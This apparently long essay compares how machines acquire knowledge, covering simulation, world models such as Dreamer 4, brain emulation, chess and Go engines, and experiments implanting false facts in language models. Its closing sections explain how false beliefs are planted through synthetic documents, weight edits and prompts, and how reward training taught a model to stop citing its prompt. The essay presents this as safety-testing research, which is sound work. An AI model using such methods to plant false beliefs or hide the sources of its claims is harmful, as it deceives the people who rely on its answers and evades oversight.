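A common remedy, which roboticists call domain randomisation, is to vary the settings between practice runs. If the friction coefficient μ varies between 0.2 and 0.6, a push at 2.2 m/s sends the block anywhere from 0.42 m to 1.25 m. The robot then gets more reward from a method that works at any friction, such as keeping its gripper on the block all the way to the mark.

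If the task allows two pushes, the robot might instead start with a test push at 1 m/s. If the block slides 0.17 m, μ is 1²/(2 × 9.81 × 0.17), or 0.3, and the block needs a second push of 1.4 m/s to cover the remaining distance. If it slides only 0.10 m, it needs 2.0 m/s. The network only has to learn that a block that slides further on the first push needs a gentler second one; it doesn't have to do this calculation. What it learns carries over to a real table whose friction nobody has measured, as long as the true value is not far outside the range the robot practised with. But varying the friction doesn't prepare the robot for a feature the simulator leaves out, such as a slope in the table.

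### A practice world learned from recordings

Instead of writing a simulator, people can train a network on recordings to predict what will follow each action. Such a network is called a world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built Dreamer 4, an agent that practises inside a world model, and tested it on Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. Finding a diamond in the game requires a long sequence of steps, including making pickaxes of wood, stone and iron, and takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

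Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its network first learned to predict the next frames of video from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate what players did on each of 20 tasks, and to predict when they would earn a reward. In the last stage, the agent practised in the world model. It started from moments in the recordings and chose its own actions, while the network predicted both the resulting frames and the rewards. Training by reward then adjusted the agent's choices, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier imitation of people.

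Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new, randomly generated world. They gave it a fixed series of prompts specifying which task to attempt next. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the episodes, made an iron one in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. Another agent started from a pretrained vision and language model but only imitated the players. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. An earlier OpenAI agent learned from 270,000 hours of web video, over 100 times as much material. It made sticks in 53% of episodes and rarely got further.

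Other agents had already found diamonds by practising in the game itself, but Dreamer 4 did so without that practice. This matters for robots that would be dangerous while half-trained. Dreamer 4's success rate of 0.7% is far too low for most uses, but practising in the world model improved the agent's results at every stage, especially on the hardest steps.

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4's world model itself by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model they tested. In that earlier model, large structures appeared after the player had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model also has flaws. It takes into account only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. If iron appeared this way during practice, the agent could receive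 an unearned reward and learn a habit that fails in the real game.

The world model learned mostly from video. In one experiment, the team gave it all the video but included the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. The model still got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions by one measure of picture accuracy, and the full benefit by another. It could also largely predict the effects of actions in two parts of the game where its training data had video but no actions. Goddu and colleagues argued that people come to understand causes by acting and by watching others act. Dreamer 4's world model learned to predict the effects of actions entirely from recordings of other players, though Goddu and colleagues could reply that predicting pictures is not understanding.

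Errors can also build up in a world model, because each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the earlier frames so that the network learns to cope with imperfect input. In *Learning through Simulation*, Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe a different remedy called Hallucinated Replay. Suppose a robot's model predicts that a door leads to a hall, but the door actually leads to a yard, and going straight on from the yard leads to the street. Ordinary training would correct the prediction about the door and teach the model what lies beyond the yard. Hallucinated Replay also teaches it to predict the street when it starts from the imaginary hall, so it can recover from its own mistake. The method does not always beat its rivals, but it does better where a model's structure is wrong and adjusting its parameters would not be enough.

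Hafner and colleagues also trained a world model on video of a real robot arm. People could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects or turn over a bowl, and the results looked physically accurate. But no robot practised in that model, so the Minecraft results show only that practice in a world model can transfer to a game with fixed, programmed rules.

### Running a model to get an answer

Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that learning by simulation is neither observation nor inference. A machine that calculates how long the walk to the garden takes when the bridge is closed has not observed the walk, though it might seem to have inferred the answer. Their argument starts from simulations in people's heads.

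Two cylindrical glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, are filled with water to the same level. If someone tips them at the same rate, the wide one spills first. People often get this wrong when asked, but they often get it right if they close their eyes and imagine tilting the glasses in their hands.

Geometry gives the same result. When a half-full glass is tilted, the water reaches the rim just as its surface meets the opposite edge of the base. A glass as wide as it is tall has to tilt by 45°, and one three times as tall as it is wide has to tilt by about 72°. Reasoning this way is inference, whereas filling two real glasses and tipping them would be observation.

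Unlike simulation, observation brings in evidence from outside. Aronowitz and Lombrozo illustrate the difference with a golfer who tends to imagine the ball landing further left than it really would. The golfer can correct their model of the swing by comparing an imagined swing with a real one, but not by comparing two imagined swings, because both come from the same model.

One could reply that the golfer observes what an internal model predicts and then infers that a real ball would do the same. Aronowitz and Lombrozo object that this inference would require some knowledge of why the internal model is reliable, which most people who imagine the glasses don't have.

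They reject the idea that simulation is inference for a similar reason. By their definition, people who infer something must be sensitive, at least implicitly, to how their premises support the conclusion. The person who imagined the glasses cannot say which facts about water or glass produced the answer, or even whether it came from a sense of movement or a mental picture. But they can find out more by rerunning the simulation with the glasses nearly full or nearly empty. Inference could not help them find out more in this way, because people who infer something already have their premises.

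Aronowitz and Lombrozo conclude that simulation suits a thinker who cannot freely experiment and who only partly understands how their own mind works. They describe simulation as "representational extraction". A person's sense of movement may contain information about how liquids behave, in a form they cannot put into words or use in an argument. Running the simulation produces an output they can state and reason from. A single run gives the person access to support they already had for a belief. Repeated runs can also show when to trust the model, which gives the person a new reason to believe later answers.

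The argument depends heavily on the definition of inference. Someone who counts any reliable step from stored information to a conclusion as inference will count imagining the glasses too. Aronowitz and Lombrozo accept that people come closer to inference as they learn how their own simulations work.

Their account also fits some machines better than others. It fits a learned world model, which produces an answer without any list of the facts behind it. It fits a hand-written route planner less well, because the planner can list every street it considered and the length of each. When the planner calculates the walk around the closed bridge, it comes much closer to inference. Both machines answer by running a model, and the difference between them is how that model got into the machine.

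### Is a computer simulation an argument or an experiment?

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about computer simulations in research. Claus Beisbart holds that a simulation is an argument, with the program's assumptions as premises and its output as the conclusion. John Norton has said much the same about thought experiments.

A simple program for the sliding block might start with a speed of 1 m/s and a μ of 0.5. Every hundredth of a second, it adds the distance covered at the current speed and then reduces the speed by μg × 0.01, or about 0.049 m/s. After 21 steps the block has stopped, and the program outputs a distance of 0.107 m. A person could write out the steps as a proof that this number follows from the starting values and the rule.

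However, the exact formula gives 0.102 m. The program is slightly off because it treats the speed as constant during each step. With steps a tenth as long, it would give 0.1024 m. An argument about the block, and not just about the program, therefore also needs the premise that the steps are short enough. Arguments from a simulation of the weather or a brain may need many such premises, and nobody may have written them all down.

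Other philosophers think a simulation resembles an experiment. The researcher sets up conditions, changes one thing at a time, waits for the outcome and is sometimes surprised by it. This describes well how people work with simulations, especially ones too complicated to follow step by step. If a simulation involves chance, researchers have to run it many times, because a single run may give an unusual result.

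But an experiment on a real table can show that μ is 0.3 when everyone thought it was 0.5, while the simulation will keep giving 0.10 m as long as its programmer believes μ is 0.5. Defenders of the comparison can answer that many experiments also use stand-ins, such as mice in medical research. But a stand-in is useful only if it resembles the real thing in the right ways, and even results in mice often don't hold in people. Kugele and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 8% of promising cancer treatments developed in animals went on to work in people. They think simulated people would be worse stand-ins, since researchers would have to show that their minds, surroundings, histories, social lives and institutions were all sufficiently like ours.

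The argument view therefore better explains why anyone should believe a simulation's output. That belief can be no better justified than the simulation's assumptions and steps. This leaves open how the builders can learn anything new from a simulation when they wrote its premises.

Simulations can teach people something new partly because people do not know everything that follows from what they believe. Aronowitz and Lombrozo take an example from the philosopher Eran Tal. Physicists were testing the Bose–Hubbard model, a theory of how certain particles behave in a lattice. An experiment in Munich in 2001 seemed to fit the theory, while one in Zurich in 2004 seemed not to. A third group then ran a computer simulation to find out what the theory predicted for such an experiment, and found that the Zurich results were what it predicted. The physicists already had the theory and the observations,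 but they used the simulation to learn that the two agreed, which a perfect reasoner could have worked out without it.

A learned world model gets its premises from data, not from a programmer. Dreamer 4's model learned from recordings, so running it can reveal a regularity that no programmer knew about. Neither kind of simulation can supply a fact that its premises don't determine. The route planner can calculate the effect of a closed bridge, but someone has to enter the closure first.

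### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would draw on information already in someone's brain, such as the memories of the town's head gardener, though philosophers disagree about whether a copy created all at once would know what the original knew. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish an emulation, which has to produce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail, from a model that only gives the same outputs.

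They illustrate this with a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a plausible answer. A true emulation would find the stored memory or report that there was none. The diary doesn't contain enough information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

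To build an emulation, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Programmers then write equations for the neurons and their connections, and adjust the equations until the model's activity matches the recordings.

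Neuroscientists generally think that learning changes the strength of the connections between neurons, so a copy of a brain needs those strengths as well as the wiring to keep a memory. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not how strong each one is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the cells. Many of these properties depend on molecules that electron microscopes mostly cannot show.

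The copy also needs rules for how its connections change with use, or it could not form new memories. It must simulate neuromodulators, the chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond, for example when an animal is hungry. Nobody yet knows which of these details an emulation can safely leave out.

The table shows the progress so far. The brain sizes for mice and people come from *Research Report* (2025), the web edition of the same study. The rest comes from Zanichelli and colleagues.

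| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, several animals | About half | Crawling and simple responses |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Feeding, grooming, walking |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million, about 1% | Activity in pieces of cortex |
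| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, mostly unchecked | Very small areas, in patients | Only tests of computing capacity |

Work on the worm shows that a wiring map is not enough to copy a brain. Researchers published the first map of the worm's neural wiring in 1986, and the OpenWorm project has been building a simulated worm since 2011. The simulated worm can crawl, but learning is still one of the project's future goals. Real worms can learn to approach a smell they have met together with food. One reason for the gap may be that signals do not travel only along the wiring. When researchers stimulated neurons in living worms and measured the effect across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from predictions based on the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

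### What the virtual flies have copied

Fly research has moved fastest. A complete map of a female fly's brain came out in 2024, and Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* now covers a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026, people used the male map to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault found that most of these demonstrations did not simulate the full path from the senses through the brain to movement. In one, the fly had been over-trained on a single music track and made little use of what it saw.

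In more serious models, each neuron simply adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. One model from 2024 gave every neuron in the female fly brain the same settings and multiplied the number of connections by a single constant, which its builders found by trial and error. Even so, it reproduced parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company connected this model to a simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body's senses to the brain and commands from a few brain neurons back to the body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. But the team set by hand how strongly each neuron's commands affect the body, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. What the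 fly sees has little effect on what it does. The company also acknowledges that learning is largely missing.

Lifelike movement is poor evidence of a faithful copy. Kugele and colleagues compare a mechanical pocket watch with a few lines of code that draw its moving hands. The drawing keeps good time, but it never needs winding and cannot show what would happen if someone tightened the spring.

*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) makes the same point with an animal experiment. Tuthill's team connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly, and used reward to train a neural network to turn the worm's nerve signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a fly, but because the added network had learned whatever was needed, the result revealed nothing about either animal. Eon's leg controllers also learned to walk, though by imitation,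 so the way Eon's fly walks is equally weak evidence about its brain.

Comparing activity inside the model with activity in living animals is a better test. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports on a fly model that Janelia researchers presented at the Society for Neuroscience's 2026 meeting. They linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons that carry commands down from the brain became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons directly made the virtual fly turn. The sphinx's walk could not have passed this test, because its worm wiring has no such neurons to compare.

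Even this success concerns abilities that flies share. Their brains are wired very much alike, and Mineault notes that this common wiring accounts for much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A model can therefore reproduce feeding or turning without capturing anything a particular fly learned. The gardener's memory of the garden's location is this kind of individual learning, as is everything else that distinguishes one person's knowledge from another's.

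To test whether a memory had carried over, researchers could train one worm or fly to avoid a smell, leave a similar animal untrained, and have both emulated by modellers who don't know which is which. Only the trained animal's emulation should avoid the smell. None of the models described here has been tested this way. A major obstacle is that researchers very rarely have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal, so they usually cannot check how an individual's connections affect its neurons' activity.

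Even a wiring map of a mouse or human brain is far off. Recent mapping work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, and names the lack of good experimental data, rather than computing power or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. Researchers can take as long as they need to slice and photograph a dead brain, but they can record activity only in a living one, and no foreseeable method can record every neuron in a mammal. They would have to infer the strength of the connections from preserved tissue, which nobody can yet do reliably even in a worm.

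## The same knowledge reached by different routes: board games and implanted facts

MYCIN advised on infections, Kalai and colleagues' models guessed birthdays, and Dreamer 4 dug for diamonds. These systems needed different knowledge, so they are a poor basis for comparing routes. Chess and Go allow a better comparison because programmers have built strong players of both games by several routes. Researchers have also given one language model the same false facts in three ways and tested how firmly it held them.

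### Chess judgement written by hand

A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it needs a way to judge unfinished positions. In older programs, people wrote this judgement in. IBM's Deep Blue worked this way when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and so did early versions of Stockfish, a free program whose code anyone can read. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the Stockfish of 2016 scored a position *s*:

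v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ measures a feature that people chose, such as which pieces each side has, how freely they can move or how safe the king is. Each *w* sets how much that feature counts. Stockfish's programmers chose the values of *w* partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning. Suppose a knight counts 3, a pawn 1 and each available move 0.1. If White is a knight ahead and a pawn behind, has four fewer moves than Black and loses 0.5 for an exposed king, the position is worth 3 − 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1 to White.

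The formula misjudges positions in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to take White's, White seems far ahead. Stockfish therefore followed captures to their end before applying the formula. To choose a move, it looked many moves ahead, assumed that both sides would play their best, and skipped lines that could not affect its choice. For example, if one move was worth at least 1 and another let the opponent win a rook at once, Stockfish could skip the opponent's other replies to the second move. It could examine about 70 million positions a second.

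### From human games to self-play

Hand-written formulas worked much less well in Go. The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which first learned to predict moves from records of strong players' games and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and in 2017 it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted their moves better than the self-taught network but played worse. A network trained on people's games scores better when it copies their mistakes, whereas a mistake in self-play tends to lose the game.

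AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Its network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability *p*, and predicts the result *v*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A programmed procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then tries out several hundred continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried, and averages the network's predictions for the positions it reaches. After each game, training adjusts the weights to reduce

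(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

Here *z* is the actual result, π is the share of the search that went to each move, and Σ means the sum over all moves. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) Suppose the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the search spent 600 of its 800 continuations on one move and 200 on another, and the network gave those moves probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the second term is 0.81. It would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network gave the moves probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

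The second term is the log loss used to train language models, with the search's move probabilities as the target instead of the next word. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns from these choices, which improves the next search. AlphaZero thus combined two routes by learning from examples that it produced itself. The rules of the game determined the final score.

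AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, with a minute per move. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, about a thousandth as many as Stockfish. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo and lost eight. In Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. During training, it also began playing all twelve of the most popular human chess openings, which nobody had shown it.

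For chess alone, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to produce the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. A single chip would have needed about five years to produce the games. The two programs also ran on different hardware during the match, so the match compared whole systems, not only hand-written and learned judgement.

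### Learning the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that replaced all of this with a learned model. One part of its network turns the board into a set of numbers. Another takes those numbers and a possible move and predicts the next set. A third uses each set to predict the best move and the winner. MuZero's numbers did not have to describe a board as long as the predictions were correct, whereas Dreamer 4's world model had to predict pictures.

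After a million training steps, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its learned model of Go still worked well in ten-second searches, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. The same program set a record for average score on 57 Atari video games. Longer searches helped less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because its model of the Atari games was less accurate.

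MuZero still depended on programmed rules outside its search. A program containing the rules ran every practice game, supplied the legal moves in each actual position and scored the result. MuZero's developers also wrote the tree search and chose how to represent the board and the moves. For chess, they gave the network the last 100 positions so that it could predict draws correctly.

### Learning from an engine's judgements

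A network can also learn chess from another program. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million online games between people and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken one processor 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. The network played by choosing the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching ahead.

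The network reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. Memorising cannot explain this, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But the network did not fully match its teacher. The table gives ratings from a tournament between programs.

| Player | How the network learned | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|---|
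| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | From Stockfish 16's estimates | 2299 | None used |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Self-play | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, at the speed used for teaching | From an older Stockfish's estimates | Not tested | 2711 |

A player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The student was rated 412 points below its teacher, so it could expect about 9% of the points. Without search, one self-taught network was rated higher than the student and the other lower, so neither route was consistently ahead. AlphaZero's network had a tenth as many weights as the student's, and Ruoss and colleagues warn that differences in training and input complicate such comparisons. Search raised both self-taught players' ratings by over 400 points.

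The student's knowledge comes from several sources. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish 16 judges positions with a neural network that learned from the estimates of an earlier version, which used human rules of thumb. Some of what grandmasters helped to write into the old formula has therefore passed through two rounds of learning, and nobody can now point to a line of code that stores a particular rule. Stockfish's documentation also credits training data from Leela, so some of the student's knowledge may have come from self-play.

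Leading chess engines still mix routes. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes as the strongest engine at the time, combined traditional search with a neural network. Leela still uses AlphaZero's training method, but its networks are now transformers, the kind used in language models. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of these networks plays at grandmaster level without search.

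### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton drew a general conclusion from results like these. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, search and learning, which are general methods that can use more and more computing power, have beaten methods built on people's understanding of a subject. He thought hand-written knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back. He counted Deep Blue as evidence because it won by searching on a huge scale. He wanted researchers to build in ways of discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

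One reply is that even AlphaZero started with a good deal of programming. Gary Marcus, later Lenat's co-author, argued in 2018 that its tree search and the rules were built in. Silver and colleagues themselves list the rules, a network shaped to fit a board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of games as built in. MuZero weakens the point about the rules, but it used the same kind of programmed search. Sutton could accept programmed search, since search is one of the general methods he recommends. People still disagree about how much else they will need to build in for subjects less tidy than board games.

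Built-in knowledge of chess can still save a lot of computing. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, gave a transformer a better way of representing positions on the board. Their model outplayed AlphaZero with an eighth of the computation and matched earlier grandmaster-level transformers with a thirtieth. Sutton might call this an early gain that more computing power will later overtake. In chess, programmed search has lasted much better than hand-written rules for judging positions.

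Chess and Go also suit self-play unusually well. Their rules are short and complete, and they determine who has won, so a program can produce as many correctly scored games as its computing budget allows. Self-play could not have revealed Adam Kalai's birthday or the location of the public garden. What a program learns from one game also doesn't transfer to another. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so only AlphaZero's method is general.

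### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

Two players of equal strength may understand the game differently. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They fed the network positions from human games and recorded its activations, the numbers each layer calculates. They then trained simple formulas, called probes, to estimate concepts such as king safety from these numbers. A probe could only add up weighted activations, so it could compute little about chess that the network had not already computed.

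Many chess concepts began to emerge in AlphaZero's network around training step 32,000 of a million, when its choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. By step 64,000, the activations after ten layers predicted Stockfish 8's overall score with an r² above 0.75, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Early in training, AlphaZero's predictions of who would win depended mostly on how many pieces each side had, and factors such as king safety became important only later. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, often ones about pawns, were hard to find.

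In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula does not need to account for this, because its search follows captures to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to look slightly ahead. The same piece of chess knowledge can therefore be in one program's search code and in another's weights.

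A successful probe does not prove that AlphaZero uses a concept, since the network might instead represent something correlated with it. This is difficult to test by changing the position, because removing the chance to capture a queen, for example, can also put a king in check.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that human concepts became harder to detect in the deeper layers of a grandmaster-level transformer. They detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. McGrath and colleagues also found that some concepts became harder to detect in AlphaZero, but they suggest that the network may have already used the information, or may store it in a form that a simple probe misses.

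In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that people did not already have. They looked for patterns of activation that distinguished the lines AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that human games did not seem to contain. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and scored higher when tested on new ones.

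An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. This is a reasonable standard, since AlphaZero is stronger than any grandmaster, but some of the players' improvement may have come from getting used to its style. The study had only four players, so the size of the effect is also uncertain. Still, it suggests that people can learn some of what a machine discovered through self-play, even though nobody had put it into words.

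### One false fact, three ways in

Playing strength depends on many judgements, so it cannot show whether two routes produce the same particular piece of knowledge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Believe It or Not* by implanting single false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. They used false facts because a model that acts on one must have got it from the experiment. Researchers want to implant beliefs partly for safety tests, for example to see how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

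The team chose 24 facts of varying plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, and others were false versions of events that could have appeared in that data. Others contained subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The "egregious" facts, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (about 230°C) rather than 350°F (about 175°C). For each fact, the team wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

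They compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Another language model wrote 20 persuasive instructions, and the team used the one that worked best. The weights stayed the same, as they do when a visitor pastes in a council notice.
- **Direct editing of weights.** A technique called AlphaEdit treats part of the network as a store of linked items and replaces one link with another, such as "350°F" with "450°F" for the best baking temperature. The team split each description into many single-sentence edits.
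- **Document training.** A language model wrote 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that supported the false fact. The team then fine-tuned Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact.

Prompting and editing resemble direct programming, because people specify what information the model should have. Training on documents is learning from data, although people chose what the model would learn from it.

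### How deeply the facts took hold

The first test was whether the model used the fact in related tasks. For the cake example, the team asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The second test was whether the model kept to the fact when challenged. The team told the model that it had recently learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. The third test compared the model's activations for the implanted fact with those for things it had learned in the usual way.

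| Method | Use in related tasks | Resistance to challenge | Resemblance to genuine knowledge inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good, except for egregious facts | Poor | Good on a simple test, poor on a stricter one |
| Direct editing | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Document training | Good, except for egregious facts | Good, except for some egregious facts | Good on a simple test; on a stricter one, good only for the most plausible facts |

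The simple internal test used a probe trained to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones. After prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the implanted fact as true and the real one as false. For the stricter test, the team put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and left another 20 facts alone. They tested each fact with a probe trained to separate true from false on the other 59. With document training, the probe correctly classified most of the false facts, but it misclassified all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

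The model may still believe a fact that the probe catches. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been responding to that difference. The test also favours document training over any other method, because the implanted facts were learned by predicting text, as was most of the genuine knowledge they are compared with.

Document training seems to have worked best because the documents were varied. A model trained on the same number of paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. To predict many kinds of documents, a model has to apply the fact in many settings. An edit changes what follows a particular phrase, and making many more edits for each claim did not consistently help. Prompting leaves the old knowledge in the weights, and a challenge can bring it back.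 The document-trained models often defended the false claims when challenged. In a test with a different model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did little to weaken the false beliefs.

Egregious facts conflict with much of what the model has already learned. After document training, the model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but marked it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. The higher the probability the original model assigned to a false answer, the better document training worked. That probability alone explained around 60% of the variation on most measures. A system's existing knowledge can therefore matter as much as how it acquires new knowledge.

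This experiment keeps the model and the fact the same, which no chess comparison does. But it covers only statements that people can write down, and it does not include training by reward or simulation. None of the false beliefs could count as knowledge, however deeply they were implanted. Even a true one might not, since the model would not know how it acquired the belief, much like the man in the philosopher Keith Lehrer's example who doesn't know he has a thermometer implanted in his head.

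### Making a model believe its prompt

Document training needs a new round of training for every fact, while a prompt can be changed in seconds. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine the two. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, and put each fact in a marked part of the prompt before its documents. They hoped the model would then treat any new statement in that part of the prompt as something it already knew. For example, if the prompt stated there that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, the model should consider the altitude when planning a visit to Canada's capital.

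They defined the belief rate as the share of answers that acted on the statement without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about facts that were not in the training data, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Some of this increase comes from the model citing the prompt less often. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the statement in 30% of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. An internalist might think the original model was in a better position, because it could cite the source of its information.

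The new beliefs were also less firm. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it backed down more often than models trained on documents about that one fact. It also did poorly on events after its training data ended, though Slocum and colleagues had found facts about such events among the easiest to implant with documents. The model had no memory of these events, so it tended to accept the prompt's claims about them. But it was still better than the single-fact models at telling real people, places and things from invented ones.

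Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model by reward to stop citing its prompt. It earned a point when it acted on the statement without naming the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. The belief rate rose further and matched single-fact training on some tests. However, the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, and they warn that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt, without believing the statement any more than before.

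They therefore also examined the model's activations with the Jacobian lens, which translates them into words. When the original model processed an answer based on a false statement, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained models, these words were about as rare as they were for true statements. The reward did not depend on the lens, so the lens results are better evidence than the belief rate. But most of the new statements came from the same generator as the training facts, and the largest model tested had 27 billion weights. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models may be harder to convince, because they know more and are better at noticing when a prompt contradicts what they know.

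## Whether it matters how a belief or representation arose

Slocum and colleagues found that a model held a false claim more firmly when it learned the claim from documents than when it read the claim in a prompt, so the route affected the model's behavior. Philosophers also consider systems that behave alike and differ only in their past. They disagree about whether history alone could make an internal state represent the world in one system but not the other, or make a true belief knowledge in one and true only by luck in the other.

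Imagine three robots that guide visitors around a town. Each has an internal state that switches on when a footbridge is closed and makes the robot take a longer route. A programmer connected the first robot's state to a sensor on the bridge's barrier and wrote the rule for the detour. The second robot practised in the town and earned a reward whenever its visitors arrived, until the state came to control its route. Engineers then copied the second robot's weights into the third, which has never guided anyone.

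### Borrowed meaning and learned meaning

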